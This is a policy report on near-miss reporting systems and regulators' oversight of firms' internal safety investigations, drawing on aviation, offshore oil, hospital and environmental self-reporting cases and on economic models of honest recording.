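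Voluntary disclosure protects the firm. If the investigation reveals that the airline failed to give its pilots required training, the airline can tell the FAA before the agency finds out. It must stop the violation at once and propose a lasting fix, which the FAA is supposed to check. The programme depends on that check. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

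NASA's reporting system exists because one airline's safety lesson did not reach its competitors. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots through an internal safety programme, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. This is perhaps the clearest case against relying on internal investigation alone, since United did everything that a duty to investigate internally would have required.

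The FAA and NASA set up ASRS in response, and it began taking reports in 1976. The FAA chose NASA to run it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards and publish reports in a searchable database. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, acted unintentionally and had no violation in the previous five years.

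A report to NASA gives only one person's account, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. ASIAS, which began in 2007, partly solves this by combining flight-recorder data from many airlines. An airline can compare its rate of unstable approaches at an airport with the other participants' rates. If they all have the same trouble with a runway, the cause is unlikely to be one airline's training.

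### Boeing's missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards, according to NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). The plug had shifted by fractions of an inch on earlier flights before it came free.

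Boeing's workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to let others repair some rivets. Boeing's instructions required them to create a removal record, which would have led to an inspection when they closed the plug again. They did not create the record, so nobody inspected the plug. For at least ten years, Boeing had struggled to get workers to follow these instructions, and the FAA had accepted corrective actions that did not work.

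At the time, Part 5 did not apply to manufacturers. Boeing had agreed to build a voluntary SMS as part of a 2015 settlement with the FAA, and the system became operational in June 2021 with the same four components as a compulsory one. Boeing's senior leaders already knew about the problems with training and with the removal instructions, and the company had begun a formal risk review of each. Both reviews were unfinished when the aircraft left the factory, so the hazards the SMS had identified were not corrected in time.

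The system was also little known on the factory floor, where none of the production workers whom investigators interviewed could describe what an SMS was. Several were comfortable raising concerns with managers, while others feared that they would look like troublemakers or suffer reprisals. The NTSB cautioned that it had interviewed only a small sample. It had planned a wider survey but dropped it after a seven-week strike, having decided that the results would no longer describe the factory as it was in 2023.

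FAA oversight did not make up for this. The agency had accepted Boeing's voluntary SMS but had not begun inspecting it, and the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet had SMS training. The FAA audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year, but without clear standards for what the audits should cover, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It also routinely discarded inspection records after five years, so an inspector preparing for an audit might have been able to see only the last five years of a ten-year problem. The NTSB recommended that the agency keep the records longer and convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

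Boeing's SMS was voluntary, new and not inspected, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failure of Part 5. But the FAA did audit Boeing's compulsory quality system, and the removal problem persisted there for a decade. Making the SMS compulsory will help only if the FAA checks whether corrections have worked. The NTSB expects the new requirement and the accompanying oversight to push Boeing to develop its SMS fully.

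The FAA has meanwhile grown more confident in Boeing, and in July 2026 it said the company could resume responsibility for certifying all its 737 Max and 787 aircraft (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety efforts*, 2026). In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

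### Can inspectors see the records?

The same inspector general has repeatedly examined how the FAA oversees airlines, which are required to have an SMS. The most recent completed audit, from February 2026, concerns United's maintenance. United would show inspectors "snippets" of its SMS records in online meetings and let them take notes, but not photos or screenshots, according to AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA’s Oversight of United’s Maintenance Practices*. Inspectors could also read the records at a United site under staff supervision, but they could not take copies away. They had trouble obtaining the airline's risk assessments, which they would need to judge whether it had taken a hazard seriously.

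Airlines have reason for this caution, because once the FAA holds a document, the public can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the law does not exempt SMS records as a category. Airlines can mark the data as confidential to signal that the FAA should withhold it. The auditors also found that the FAA had not properly trained its inspectors to obtain SMS data, and some were apparently unaware that they could request it. The FAA's legal power to inspect was therefore less effective than it appeared, partly because the agency did not use it. United replied that it works with the FAA every day and has long supported giving the agency the resources it needs (Fortune, 2026).

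Those resources are thin. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, Behm (2026) told Congress on behalf of the inspector general that one in three inspector positions at the FAA's United office was vacant. The office failed to complete 8 of 22 required inspections of United's main repair contractors in fiscal year 2023 and 13 of 22 the next year. Inspectors sometimes used video to examine what they would normally need to see in person. Even so, the FAA visits airlines far more often than OSHA visited chemical plants in the decade before Texas City, and it has an office dedicated to a single large airline. More visits would not have fully solved the problem at United, because the inspectors also needed to take the evidence away and study it.

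In a July 2025 audit of SkyWest, the DOT Office of Inspector General found similar delays. It said slow access to the airline's data was one reason the FAA had left a maintenance problem unresolved for more than four years, and it recommended a formal process for escalating such delays. In an October 2024 audit of Boeing's production, which the NTSB cites, the office recommended that the FAA periodically evaluate the company's SMS.

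The most worrying result comes from an older report by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021). It sampled 185 cases in which American Airlines had broken maintenance rules. In 171 of them (92%), FAA inspectors had accepted an analysis that missed the true root cause. The FAA also closed cases before the airline had carried out its corrections. Inspectors did not routinely check how American rated its risks, partly because the FAA had not trained them to. These were rule violations and not necessarily near-misses, and a root cause is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the share is higher than the one Manuele found in other industries, and here a regulator had reviewed and approved the analyses.

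The inspector general tends to audit airlines that have already caused concern, so these findings may not describe a typical airline. But the FAA has been slow to respond to the findings. By February 2026 it had not implemented all the recommendations made since 2019 for better reviews of airlines' SMSs and data, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). The FAA agreed at least in part with every recommendation in the United audit and promised to finish its response by 31 December 2026.

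### How much credit does each layer deserve?

From February 2009, when a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, until the midair collision over Washington in January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The SMS rule does not explain this record well, because airlines had until 2018 to comply, more than halfway through that period. Some airlines had voluntarily built an SMS before then, which makes the timing less decisive, but the legal duty did not prompt them to do so.

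The effects of the other layers are similarly hard to isolate. ASRS is 50 years old, ASAP dates from the 1990s and ASIAS from 2007, and over the same decades airlines adopted better engines, better simulators and equipment that warns pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Large airlines had most of these at once, so researchers have no comparable group that had a duty to investigate internally without the reporting channels, or the reverse. Researchers also cannot judge a programme by the number of reports it receives, because a rise may mean more danger or more honest reporting.

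The FAA's evidence for the rule does not settle whether the rule works. Its 2015 justification drew on an analysis that initially identified 172 past accidents. Analysts can judge which past accidents a safety management system (SMS) might have prevented, but a firm may have the right procedures on paper and still fail to act, as Boeing did. American Airlines had gone nearly two decades without a fatal accident when auditors found that most of the root cause analyses they sampled were wrong. Either other safeguards and the equipment were compensating for poor investigations, or the airline was lucky.

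The charter industry may soon provide a better test. Its firms must have an SMS by May 2027, and researchers could compare their incident rates before and after that date with those of airlines, which have had one for years. Researchers would need flight-recorder data, because the new reporting systems will increase the number of incidents that firms record.

For now, the individual cases are more informative than the overall record. The 1974 crash is good evidence that an internal warning can fail to reach the people who need it, and ASRS and ASIAS directly address that problem. The evidence for Part 5 is weaker. Part 5 gives firms a sensible procedure for using a bad landing to make later ones safer, but the audits suggest that the FAA often cannot tell whether firms have followed it well. Combining internal investigation with reporting has probably contributed to aviation's record, but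 nobody can say how much the internal duty contributed on its own.

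## What does a regulator gain or lose when reports are sent to it?

A regulator that receives near-miss reports from a whole industry can pass on the kind of warning that United's pilots had in 1974 and TWA's did not. It can also see patterns that no single firm has enough events to notice. But it has to read the reports and decide what to do about them, and in three large US systems this has proved much harder than collecting them.

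### How pooling reveals a pattern

Suppose one model of gauge sticks on average 0.2 times a year, or once in five years, at each of ten firms. A single failure looks like bad luck, so managers may suspect a design fault only after a second. If the failures occur at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least two in a year is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m), where m is the average number per year.

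For one firm, m is 0.2 and the chance of at least two failures in a year is about 2%, while for a body that receives reports from all ten firms, m is 2 and the chance is about 59%. On average, one firm would take ten years to collect two failures, and the ten firms together would take one year. If a firm kept its reports for five years, as OSHA requires of chemical firms, it would have only a 26% chance of seeing the failure at least twice in that time.

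These figures depend on failures being independent and occurring at the same steady rate at every firm. Gauges from a bad batch would not be independent, because several would fail together. The figures also depend on firms detecting and reporting every failure, and on the recipient being able to tell when two reports describe the same fault. The advantage shrinks quickly as more failures go undetected or unreported.

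| Whose events the reader sees | Average number a year | Chance of two or more in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm, complete records | 0.2 | 2% |
| Ten firms, all failures reported | 2 | 59% |
| Ten firms, half reported | 1 | 26% |
| Ten firms, one in ten reported | 0.2 | 2% |

Reporting can be nearly complete for some events. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At that rate, the regulator in the example would have a 54% chance of seeing a repeat. But these collisions are hard to miss and rarely anyone's fault, while a technician who finds a gauge stuck because of skipped maintenance has more reason to keep quiet.

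Somebody would also have to investigate the repeated failures. If the ten firms were prone to 100 kinds of failure, each at this rate, about 59 kinds would appear at least twice in the pooled reports each year. The investigation would need to find out which of the 59 had a common cause that firms could fix.

### Other benefits, and the objections

A regulator also learns of failures sooner from reports than from inspections. With the same numbers, the average wait between a failure at one firm and the next at any of the other nine is less than seven months. A regulator that relied on yearly inspections would often learn of the first failure too late to warn the other firms before the second.

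Reporting also lets someone outside the firm judge the event. Amoco and BP did not treat most of the vapour clouds at Texas City as safety incidents, but an engineer with no stake in the refinery's budget might have. If the regulator publishes the reports, legislators and journalists can check whether it responded.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants AI companies to report certain incidents to an independent outside body, using a standard set of details. One reason is that voluntary reporting in US healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. CSET also proposes a separate agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents, which implies that a report alone does not explain much.

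The main objection is that firms may write reports that satisfy the law but reveal as little as possible. A firm that has to describe its own mistake to an agency that can fine it will probably involve its lawyers, and the report may be accurate but useless to another firm's engineers. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. Fines hold firms responsible but deter the candid reports that others could learn from.

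The lower the threshold for reporting, the more harmless events the regulator has to sort through to find a serious warning. A central database also puts every firm's weaknesses in one place, where a thief or a hostile government could find them. Reports from AI companies could include working methods for defeating a model's safeguards.

A regulator may collect warnings and do nothing. This could be worse than having no reports, because people who report a hazard may assume that somebody is dealing with it.

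### Close encounters over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac on Route 4, a charted path that passed under the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

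The NTSB then counted 15,214 earlier close encounters between airliners and helicopters at the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

The FAA already had access to most of the evidence in the DCA midair collision case. The NTSB's chairwoman presented the board's full analysis to Congress in February 2026, and *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes several overlapping sources of that evidence.

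| Source | Period | Events near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system for flagging risky traffic | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height |
| Radar records for helicopters on two routes | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet, 348 of them within 500 feet |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems | April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 instructions a month to climb or descend |
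| Airline pilots' confidential reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters |

The pilots' reports averaged about 1.5 a month, a tenth of the number of collision-avoidance instructions. The two counts cover different periods and slightly different events, and pilots also reported through other channels. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator relying on this one channel would have been in a situation close to the bottom row of the Poisson table. The automatic records were far more complete, but the FAA had not used the radar data to track close encounters before the crash. Some of the other automatic data was available through ASIAS, the shared airline database, but was not actively monitored there.

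Where FAA staff did review events, they mostly asked whether someone had broken a rule. The automatic system generated 874 preliminary risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none as a near midair collision. They did not normally check the voluntary reports, in which pilots and controllers described close calls during the same period. The FAA also had no standard measure of how close was too close, so that judgment depended on the reviewer.

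The tower's own controllers did recognise the danger. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, and a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why nothing changed. They also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for traffic on the ground. Its rules also required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had carried one out.

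The information did not reach the people flying the aircraft either. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their flights set off collision warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had a safety management system and took part in ASIAS, but did not have the FAA's data on close encounters. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, and the helicopter's brigade had received no reports of near midair collisions in the area from its pilots.

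NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations as part of the official cause of the crash. This was only partly a failure of external reporting, because the FAA employs the controllers and designed the route, making it the operator as well as the regulator. A separate office within the FAA has overseen the air traffic division since 2004, but the division itself reviewed the automatic reports. The FAA therefore resembled BP more than OSHA, because it was judging warnings about its own operation.

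The case therefore also counts against internal investigation. The air traffic division had a well-documented safety management system, but the NTSB concluded that managers did not follow its principles, and some staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. An independent regulator might have taken the reports more seriously, but that is far from certain, because FAA inspectors accepted many inadequate root cause analyses from American Airlines.

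One smaller finding supports keeping internal records. On the night of the crash, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to separate the jobs. Until 2023, supervisors had to log when and why they combined them. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement made supervisors less likely to consider the risk of doing so, so writing the record may have been useful even if nobody outside the tower read it.

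On 11 March 2025 the NTSB called the arrangement "an intolerable risk to aviation safety" when it published its urgent recommendations. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The controllers had been asking for much the same change for years, but they had no public platform and no crash to cite.

The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. In July 2026, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed.

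### Pennsylvania's 326,672 reports

Controllers in Washington also had to deal with too many warnings. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts in US air traffic control are nuisance alerts. Rates this high may make controllers slower to respond to a real alert. A regulator that requires firms to report every harmless event may have the same problem on a larger scale.

Pennsylvania has come closest to trying this. Its hospitals have had to report both harmful and harmless events since June 2004, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Reporting Requirements*. The law calls an event that injures a patient and requires extra care a "serious event". An "incident" could have injured the patient but either caused no injury or required no extra care. Incidents include a wrong drug that a nurse catches in time and one that a patient takes without needing treatment.

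Hospitals, surgical centres and other acute care facilities filed 326,672 reports in 2025, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). Of these, 96% were of incidents, which did little or no harm, so the state received 24 incident reports for every report of a serious event.

All the reports go to the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency set up to learn from them. Only serious events are also reported to the Department of Health, which regulates the facilities and oversees their licences, so hospitals can describe harmless incidents without alerting their regulator. The law also lets health workers report a serious event anonymously if they think their employer is mishandling it, but the Authority received only seven valid such reports in 2025.

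The Authority cannot study most of the reports it receives in any depth. Its annual report, Patient Safety Authority (2026), lists a research director, a data analyst, three research scientists and some contractors. If each report took ten minutes, reading them all would require about 30 people working full-time. The Authority spent $7.8 million in 2025, or about $24 per acute care report, and that money also paid for training, software and work with nursing homes.

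Its researchers mainly use the database to study particular problems. For example, Ro (2026) examined one year's serious drug errors in *Analysis of Serious Medication Error Events Reported to PA-PSRS in 2025*. Other articles have covered falls by patients who were about to go home and tourniquets left on after blood tests. One reviewed 336 events involving language barriers, which would average fewer than two for each of the state's 215 hospitals. Pooling reports helps here because a hospital with one or two such events could easily miss the problem.

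The Authority also employs 12 regional advisers to bring these lessons to facilities. In a year-long project on infections at surgical centres, its staff made 387 in-person visits. A database alone could not do this, and the advisers may be the most useful part of the system.

It is much harder to establish whether patients are safer. Reports of the most harmful events fell 5.8% in 2025, but Kepner and Jones warn that year-to-year changes may reflect differences in reporting. Total reports rose 9.5% in 2024, which the Authority's director welcomed as a sign of a culture that supports safety, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. If more reports and fewer harmful events both count as good news, almost any result can look like success. The annual report measures the Authority's impact through reporting, readership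 and attendance, and does not estimate how many injuries the Authority has prevented. A better test would compare independently recorded injuries, such as those in patients' medical charts, between Pennsylvania and states that do not require reports of harmless events.

### Keeping near-misses from the enforcer

SafeOCS, a reporting system for offshore oil and gas, separates learning from punishment more than Pennsylvania does. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, pays for the system, but the Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it. According to SafeOCS, the law protects company-identifying data from release to the public, the regulator and other agencies.

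The system has three parts. Two require operators to report failures, one for the equipment that controls pressure in a well and the other for certain safety valves. The third collects near-misses and is voluntary. SafeOCS's *About ISD* explains that a company that joins signs an agreement and uploads its data, and that the bureau's analysts remove duplicates and look for trends across the industry.

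In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that companies responsible for more than 90% of offshore production took part in the voluntary side of SafeOCS. But Safety+Health's *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon* notes that not every operator or contractor participates. Contractors do at least 80% of the work offshore, so the people most likely to witness a near-miss may work for a company that does not report.

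The near-miss programme has also published little lately. The bureau last updated its public dashboard in April 2023, then paused it because readers might have worked out which companies had supplied the data. It is trying to recruit more participants to reduce that risk. A few large companies probably produce most of the oil, so the programme can cover nearly all production and still have too few members to keep any of them anonymous. Recruitment is difficult because companies want anonymity before they join, and the bureau can't offer it until more of them do.

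The compulsory programmes have produced much more. In 2017, 18 of the 25 active operators in the Gulf logged failures of well control equipment, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The bureau updates its dashboards on equipment failures every month. In January 2026 it published a study of safety valve failures from 2017 to 2024 that compared valve designs, operating conditions and maintenance. An operator could use such a study to choose a valve for a deep well, but could not have compiled it alone.

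Compulsion may not be the only reason for the difference. A failed valve is a fairly clear event that companies can report in standard categories, while a near-miss may need a long description that reveals where it happened. Neither programme's publications establish that accidents have become rarer. Confidentiality also limits what the regulator can learn. It can learn from SafeOCS that a valve often fails, but it still needs inspectors to find out which operator neglected to maintain it.

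### When a report adds something to inspection

An inspector with full access to a firm's files can usually learn more about one event than a regulator can from a form. A report is worth requiring if it lets the regulator do something the inspector cannot, such as warning other firms before they have the same failure. To warn them, the regulator needs a way to contact those firms and enough technical detail to tell them what to change.

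It also needs a definition that different reviewers would apply in the same way. The NTSB's proposed measure of a close encounter would provide one for aircraft, and valve failure provides one offshore. Where the event leaves an automatic record, the regulator should be able to check the reports against it. Without that check, the regulator cannot know what share of events is being reported.

The reporting threshold should depend on how many reports the regulator's staff can study. Five analysts could spend a working day on each of about 1,200 reports a year, but they would have only a small fraction of the time they would need to read all of Pennsylvania's. A small agency would do better to require reports only of the few near-misses that could have been catastrophic, and to leave the rest in the firm's log for inspectors.

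Someone must have both the authority to order a correction and a duty to respond to reports. Washington's controllers might have got further if the FAA had been required, within a few months, to accept their proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. The official who decides should also not be responsible for the operation the report concerns.

A regulator that meets these conditions can also use reports to improve its inspections. With near-miss reports, OSHA could have looked beyond Texas City's low injury rate and compared the refinery's reports with the logbooks on site. It could also have visited refineries that reported nothing for years while similar plants reported regularly.

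## What makes a firm record its near-misses honestly?

Inspectors can compare a firm's near-miss records with its logbooks, but Amoco and BP left most of the vapour clouds at Texas City out of their safety records altogether. A firm that leaves an event out saves the cost of investigating it and avoids creating a document that others could use against it. If the firm cares only about its own costs, it has enough reason to keep an honest record when

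pF + b > c + qL

where:

- p is the chance that a regulator catches the omission
- F is the penalty for the omission
- b is the value to the firm of fixing the fault
- c is the cost of investigating
- q is the chance that someone uses the record against the firm
- L is the firm's loss if they do

### Putting numbers on the choice

As an illustration, suppose a refinery has a vapour release that does not ignite. An investigation would cost $50,000, and fixing the fault would be worth $100,000 after paying for the repair. There is a 5% chance that the record will surface in a lawsuit or an enforcement case and cost the refinery $4 million, an expected loss of $200,000. An honest record therefore costs $250,000 and brings in $100,000, so it makes financial sense only if the expected penalty for leaving the event out, pF, exceeds $150,000.

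OSHA set its maximum penalty for a serious violation at $16,550 in January 2025. Even if inspectors caught every omission, that penalty would be only about a ninth of what the example requires. The maximum for a wilful violation, $165,514, would be enough only if inspectors caught more than nine in ten omissions. With a penalty of $1 million, they would need to catch 15% of omissions.

That is still far above OSHA's record. In the decade before the Texas City explosion, OSHA carried out planned process safety inspections at a rate of about one per facility every 500 years. A facility therefore had about a 1% chance of such an inspection during the five years that a firm must keep an investigation report. With that chance, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million, even if the inspector always found the omission. OSHA can cite a firm for many violations at once, as it did with BP after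 the explosion, but BP's fine came to only about $70,000 per violation.

More inspections would raise p, the chance that an omission is found, and so would making omissions easier to find. For example, if a refinery has to keep its automatic pressure and level readings, an inspector can pick a few relief valve openings at random from those readings and ask for the matching near-miss entries.

The inequality treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice a technician who skipped maintenance weighs their own job against the firm's interests. It also ignores the chance that an honest record will help the firm in court by showing that the firm found and repaired a fault. And b is worth $100,000 only if managers act on the investigation. At Texas City, managers left many recommendations unfinished, so they had less to gain from more recommendations.

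### What changes when the record leaves the firm

A duty to file reports changes the terms on both sides, but it raises p only if the regulator follows up on firms that report unusually few near-misses.

Filing usually raises q, because the agency that receives the record may be able to fine the firm, and outsiders may obtain the record through a public records request. L may also rise if publicity adds to the cost of a fine or lawsuit. The law can reverse both effects by limiting how the agency and the courts may use a report. The table keeps c at $50,000 and b at $100,000, and its values for q and L are again illustrative.

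| What happens to the record | q | L | pF must exceed | Omissions to catch with a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays with the firm | 5% | $4 million | $150,000 | 15% |
| It goes to the regulator without protection | 15% | $4 million | $550,000 | 55% |
| It goes to a regulator that may not fine the firm over it | 15% | $2 million | $250,000 | 25% |
| It goes to the regulator, and the law bars most fines and lawsuits based on it | 1% | $4 million | Nothing | None |

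With the strongest protection, the refinery keeps an honest record without any threat, because it gains more from the repair than it risks. If managers saw no value in the repair, pF would have to exceed $90,000 even with that protection.

The inequality leaves out the benefit to other firms when a regulator passes on a warning. The firm that wrote the report bears the risk but gets nothing extra in return, which is a reason for the law to reduce that risk.

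### When looking for faults raises the fine

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) makes the standard economic case for self-reporting. Suppose a firm that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of paying a $1 million fine, an average of $100,000. The regulator can offer a fixed fine of just under $100,000 to any firm that reports itself. Reporting is then slightly cheaper on average than staying silent, and breaking the rule costs almost as much as before, so the fine still deters. The regulator saves the effort of catching firms that report, and those firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

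Firms in that model already know what they have done. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied firms that have to investigate to find out, as a firm more often does after a near-miss. One of their examples is the Coors brewery in Colorado, which discovered through a costly environmental review that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the violations without the review.

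Pfaff and Sanchirico show that ordinary fines cannot encourage firms both to look for harm and to fix it. In one of their examples, the regulator has a 30% chance of finding a harm if the firm has investigated, because the investigation leaves documents and witnesses, and a 15% chance if it has not. Suppose the harm is $1 million and the firm could fix it for $600,000. To make the expected fine equal the harm for a firm that has investigated, the regulator must set the fine at about $3.3 million. That firm will fix the harm. But a firm that never investigates faces an expected fine of only $500,000, which is less than the cost of the repair, so it does better not to look, and the harm remains.

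Investigating can also make a firm worse off when the fault is not worth fixing. If the repair cost $2 million, the firm would leave the fault in place whether or not it investigated, so investigating would only double the expected fine.

Their ideal solution is to impose a heavier fine on firms that did not investigate, here about $6.7 million, so that the expected fine is $1 million whether or not a firm investigates. A regulator rarely knows how hard a firm looked, so they suggest relying on evidence the regulator can see, such as how the violation came to light. In their example, among firms that are caught, the firm's own documents reveal the violation for 70% of those that investigated but only 20% of those that did not. The regulator can therefore set a much lower fine when such documents revealed the violation. The article puts this lower fine at one-third of the harm, but its detection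 rates require a fine of one and a third times the harm, compared with eight times the harm when there are no such documents.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider a discount for firms that disclose, but warn that a firm might confess to minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. Another option is an extra fine for any harm the firm would have fixed had it known about it. This would punish a firm for not knowing, whereas criminal law tends to punish a firm more if it knew.

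For near-misses, Pfaff and Sanchirico's argument suggests a low penalty, or none, when an inspector learns of an event from the firm's log, and a high penalty when the inspector finds it in the control room data but not in the log. The regulator would need to keep inspecting for this to work. They compare these inspections to an army, which costs money even in peacetime.

### What happened when polluters reported themselves

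Since 1995, EPA's Audit Policy has reduced fines for firms that disclose their own violations. In its original form, the policy waived the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within ten days, corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excluded violations that had caused serious harm or might have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment". A refinery that broke an environmental rule and narrowly avoided an explosion might get no reduction, even though its near-miss would be especially valuable to study.

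Toffel and Short (2007) report in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy from 1997 to 2003 to disclose violations ranging from missing paperwork to missing pollution controls. They also review evidence that firms are more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution, which suggests that p matters even in a voluntary programme. They cite later work by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who suggest that firms did not use the policy for significant violations because it offered them a bad deal.

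*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators shifted their attention away from firms that disclosed voluntarily, and that those firms went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Better compliance alone would be weak evidence of real improvement, because inspectors who visit less often may find fewer violations. The evidence on pollution is more persuasive. A 2008 working version of the study found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. But it found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, not at those with a history of problems.

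Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, reached a similar conclusion by testing when promises to self-regulate led to real improvements in a sample of US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

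All of these firms chose to disclose or make a commitment, so they may have been better managed to begin with. A compulsory near-miss log would also cover firms that would never have volunteered. For those firms, the evidence favours continuing inspections over trusting a self-reporting programme. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

### The harm that hospitals did not record

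Hospitals are a more direct test of whether organisations record what goes wrong. Those that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, must track medical errors and harm to patients, analyse the causes and take preventive action. This is close to a duty to investigate internally. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) did not rely on the hospitals' own counts when it checked how well this requirement worked.

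*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012) used the medical records of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 to identify events in which care had harmed them, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on those events. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, but the systems had captured only an estimated 14% of the events. The figure for near-misses may well be lower, because these events had harmed patients and near-misses do not.

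Hospital administrators said staff had not considered about three in five of all the events to be reportable. Another quarter were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Of the 40 events that staff did report, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five.

The inequality assumes that the firm knows about an event and decides whether to record it. At these hospitals, most of the unrecorded events were left out because staff did not think they counted. A larger penalty would not directly change their minds, although it might give a hospital more reason to train them. HHS OIG recommended a list of events that hospitals could use in that training. Hospitals also faced little outside pressure. The private accreditors that inspected most of them said they would not examine a reporting system unless they had already seen signs of a problem.

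A later study repeated the exercise for October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The later study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, so the apparent improvement may not be real. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that many hospitals still used narrow definitions of harm and investigated few of the events they did capture. It recommended that the agency that runs Medicare make inspectors prioritise the duty to track harm. The recommendation closed in November 2025 without the agency carrying it out.

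External reporting was even worse. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* found that about 12% of the 2008 patients' events met a state's criteria for compulsory reporting, but hospitals reported only about 1% of events. The hospitals' own systems had missed most of the events that should have gone to the states, so a reporting duty could not make up for poor internal records.

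Hospitals also failed to report some events that they had recorded internally. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals reported five of the 15 events in the 2018 sample that they had captured and were legally required to report. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In one, a patient with dying intestinal tissue had waited five days for surgery. Hospitals asked about unreported infections had either misread the criteria or could not tell whether anyone had sent a report. Fifteen events is a very small sample, but these cases suggest that confusion can prevent reports even when a hospital isn't trying to hide anything.

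### Lawsuits and privilege

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. A near-miss report may show that managers knew about a faulty gauge months before it caused an explosion. Privilege protects certain documents from discovery, so q is lower for a firm that can rely on it.

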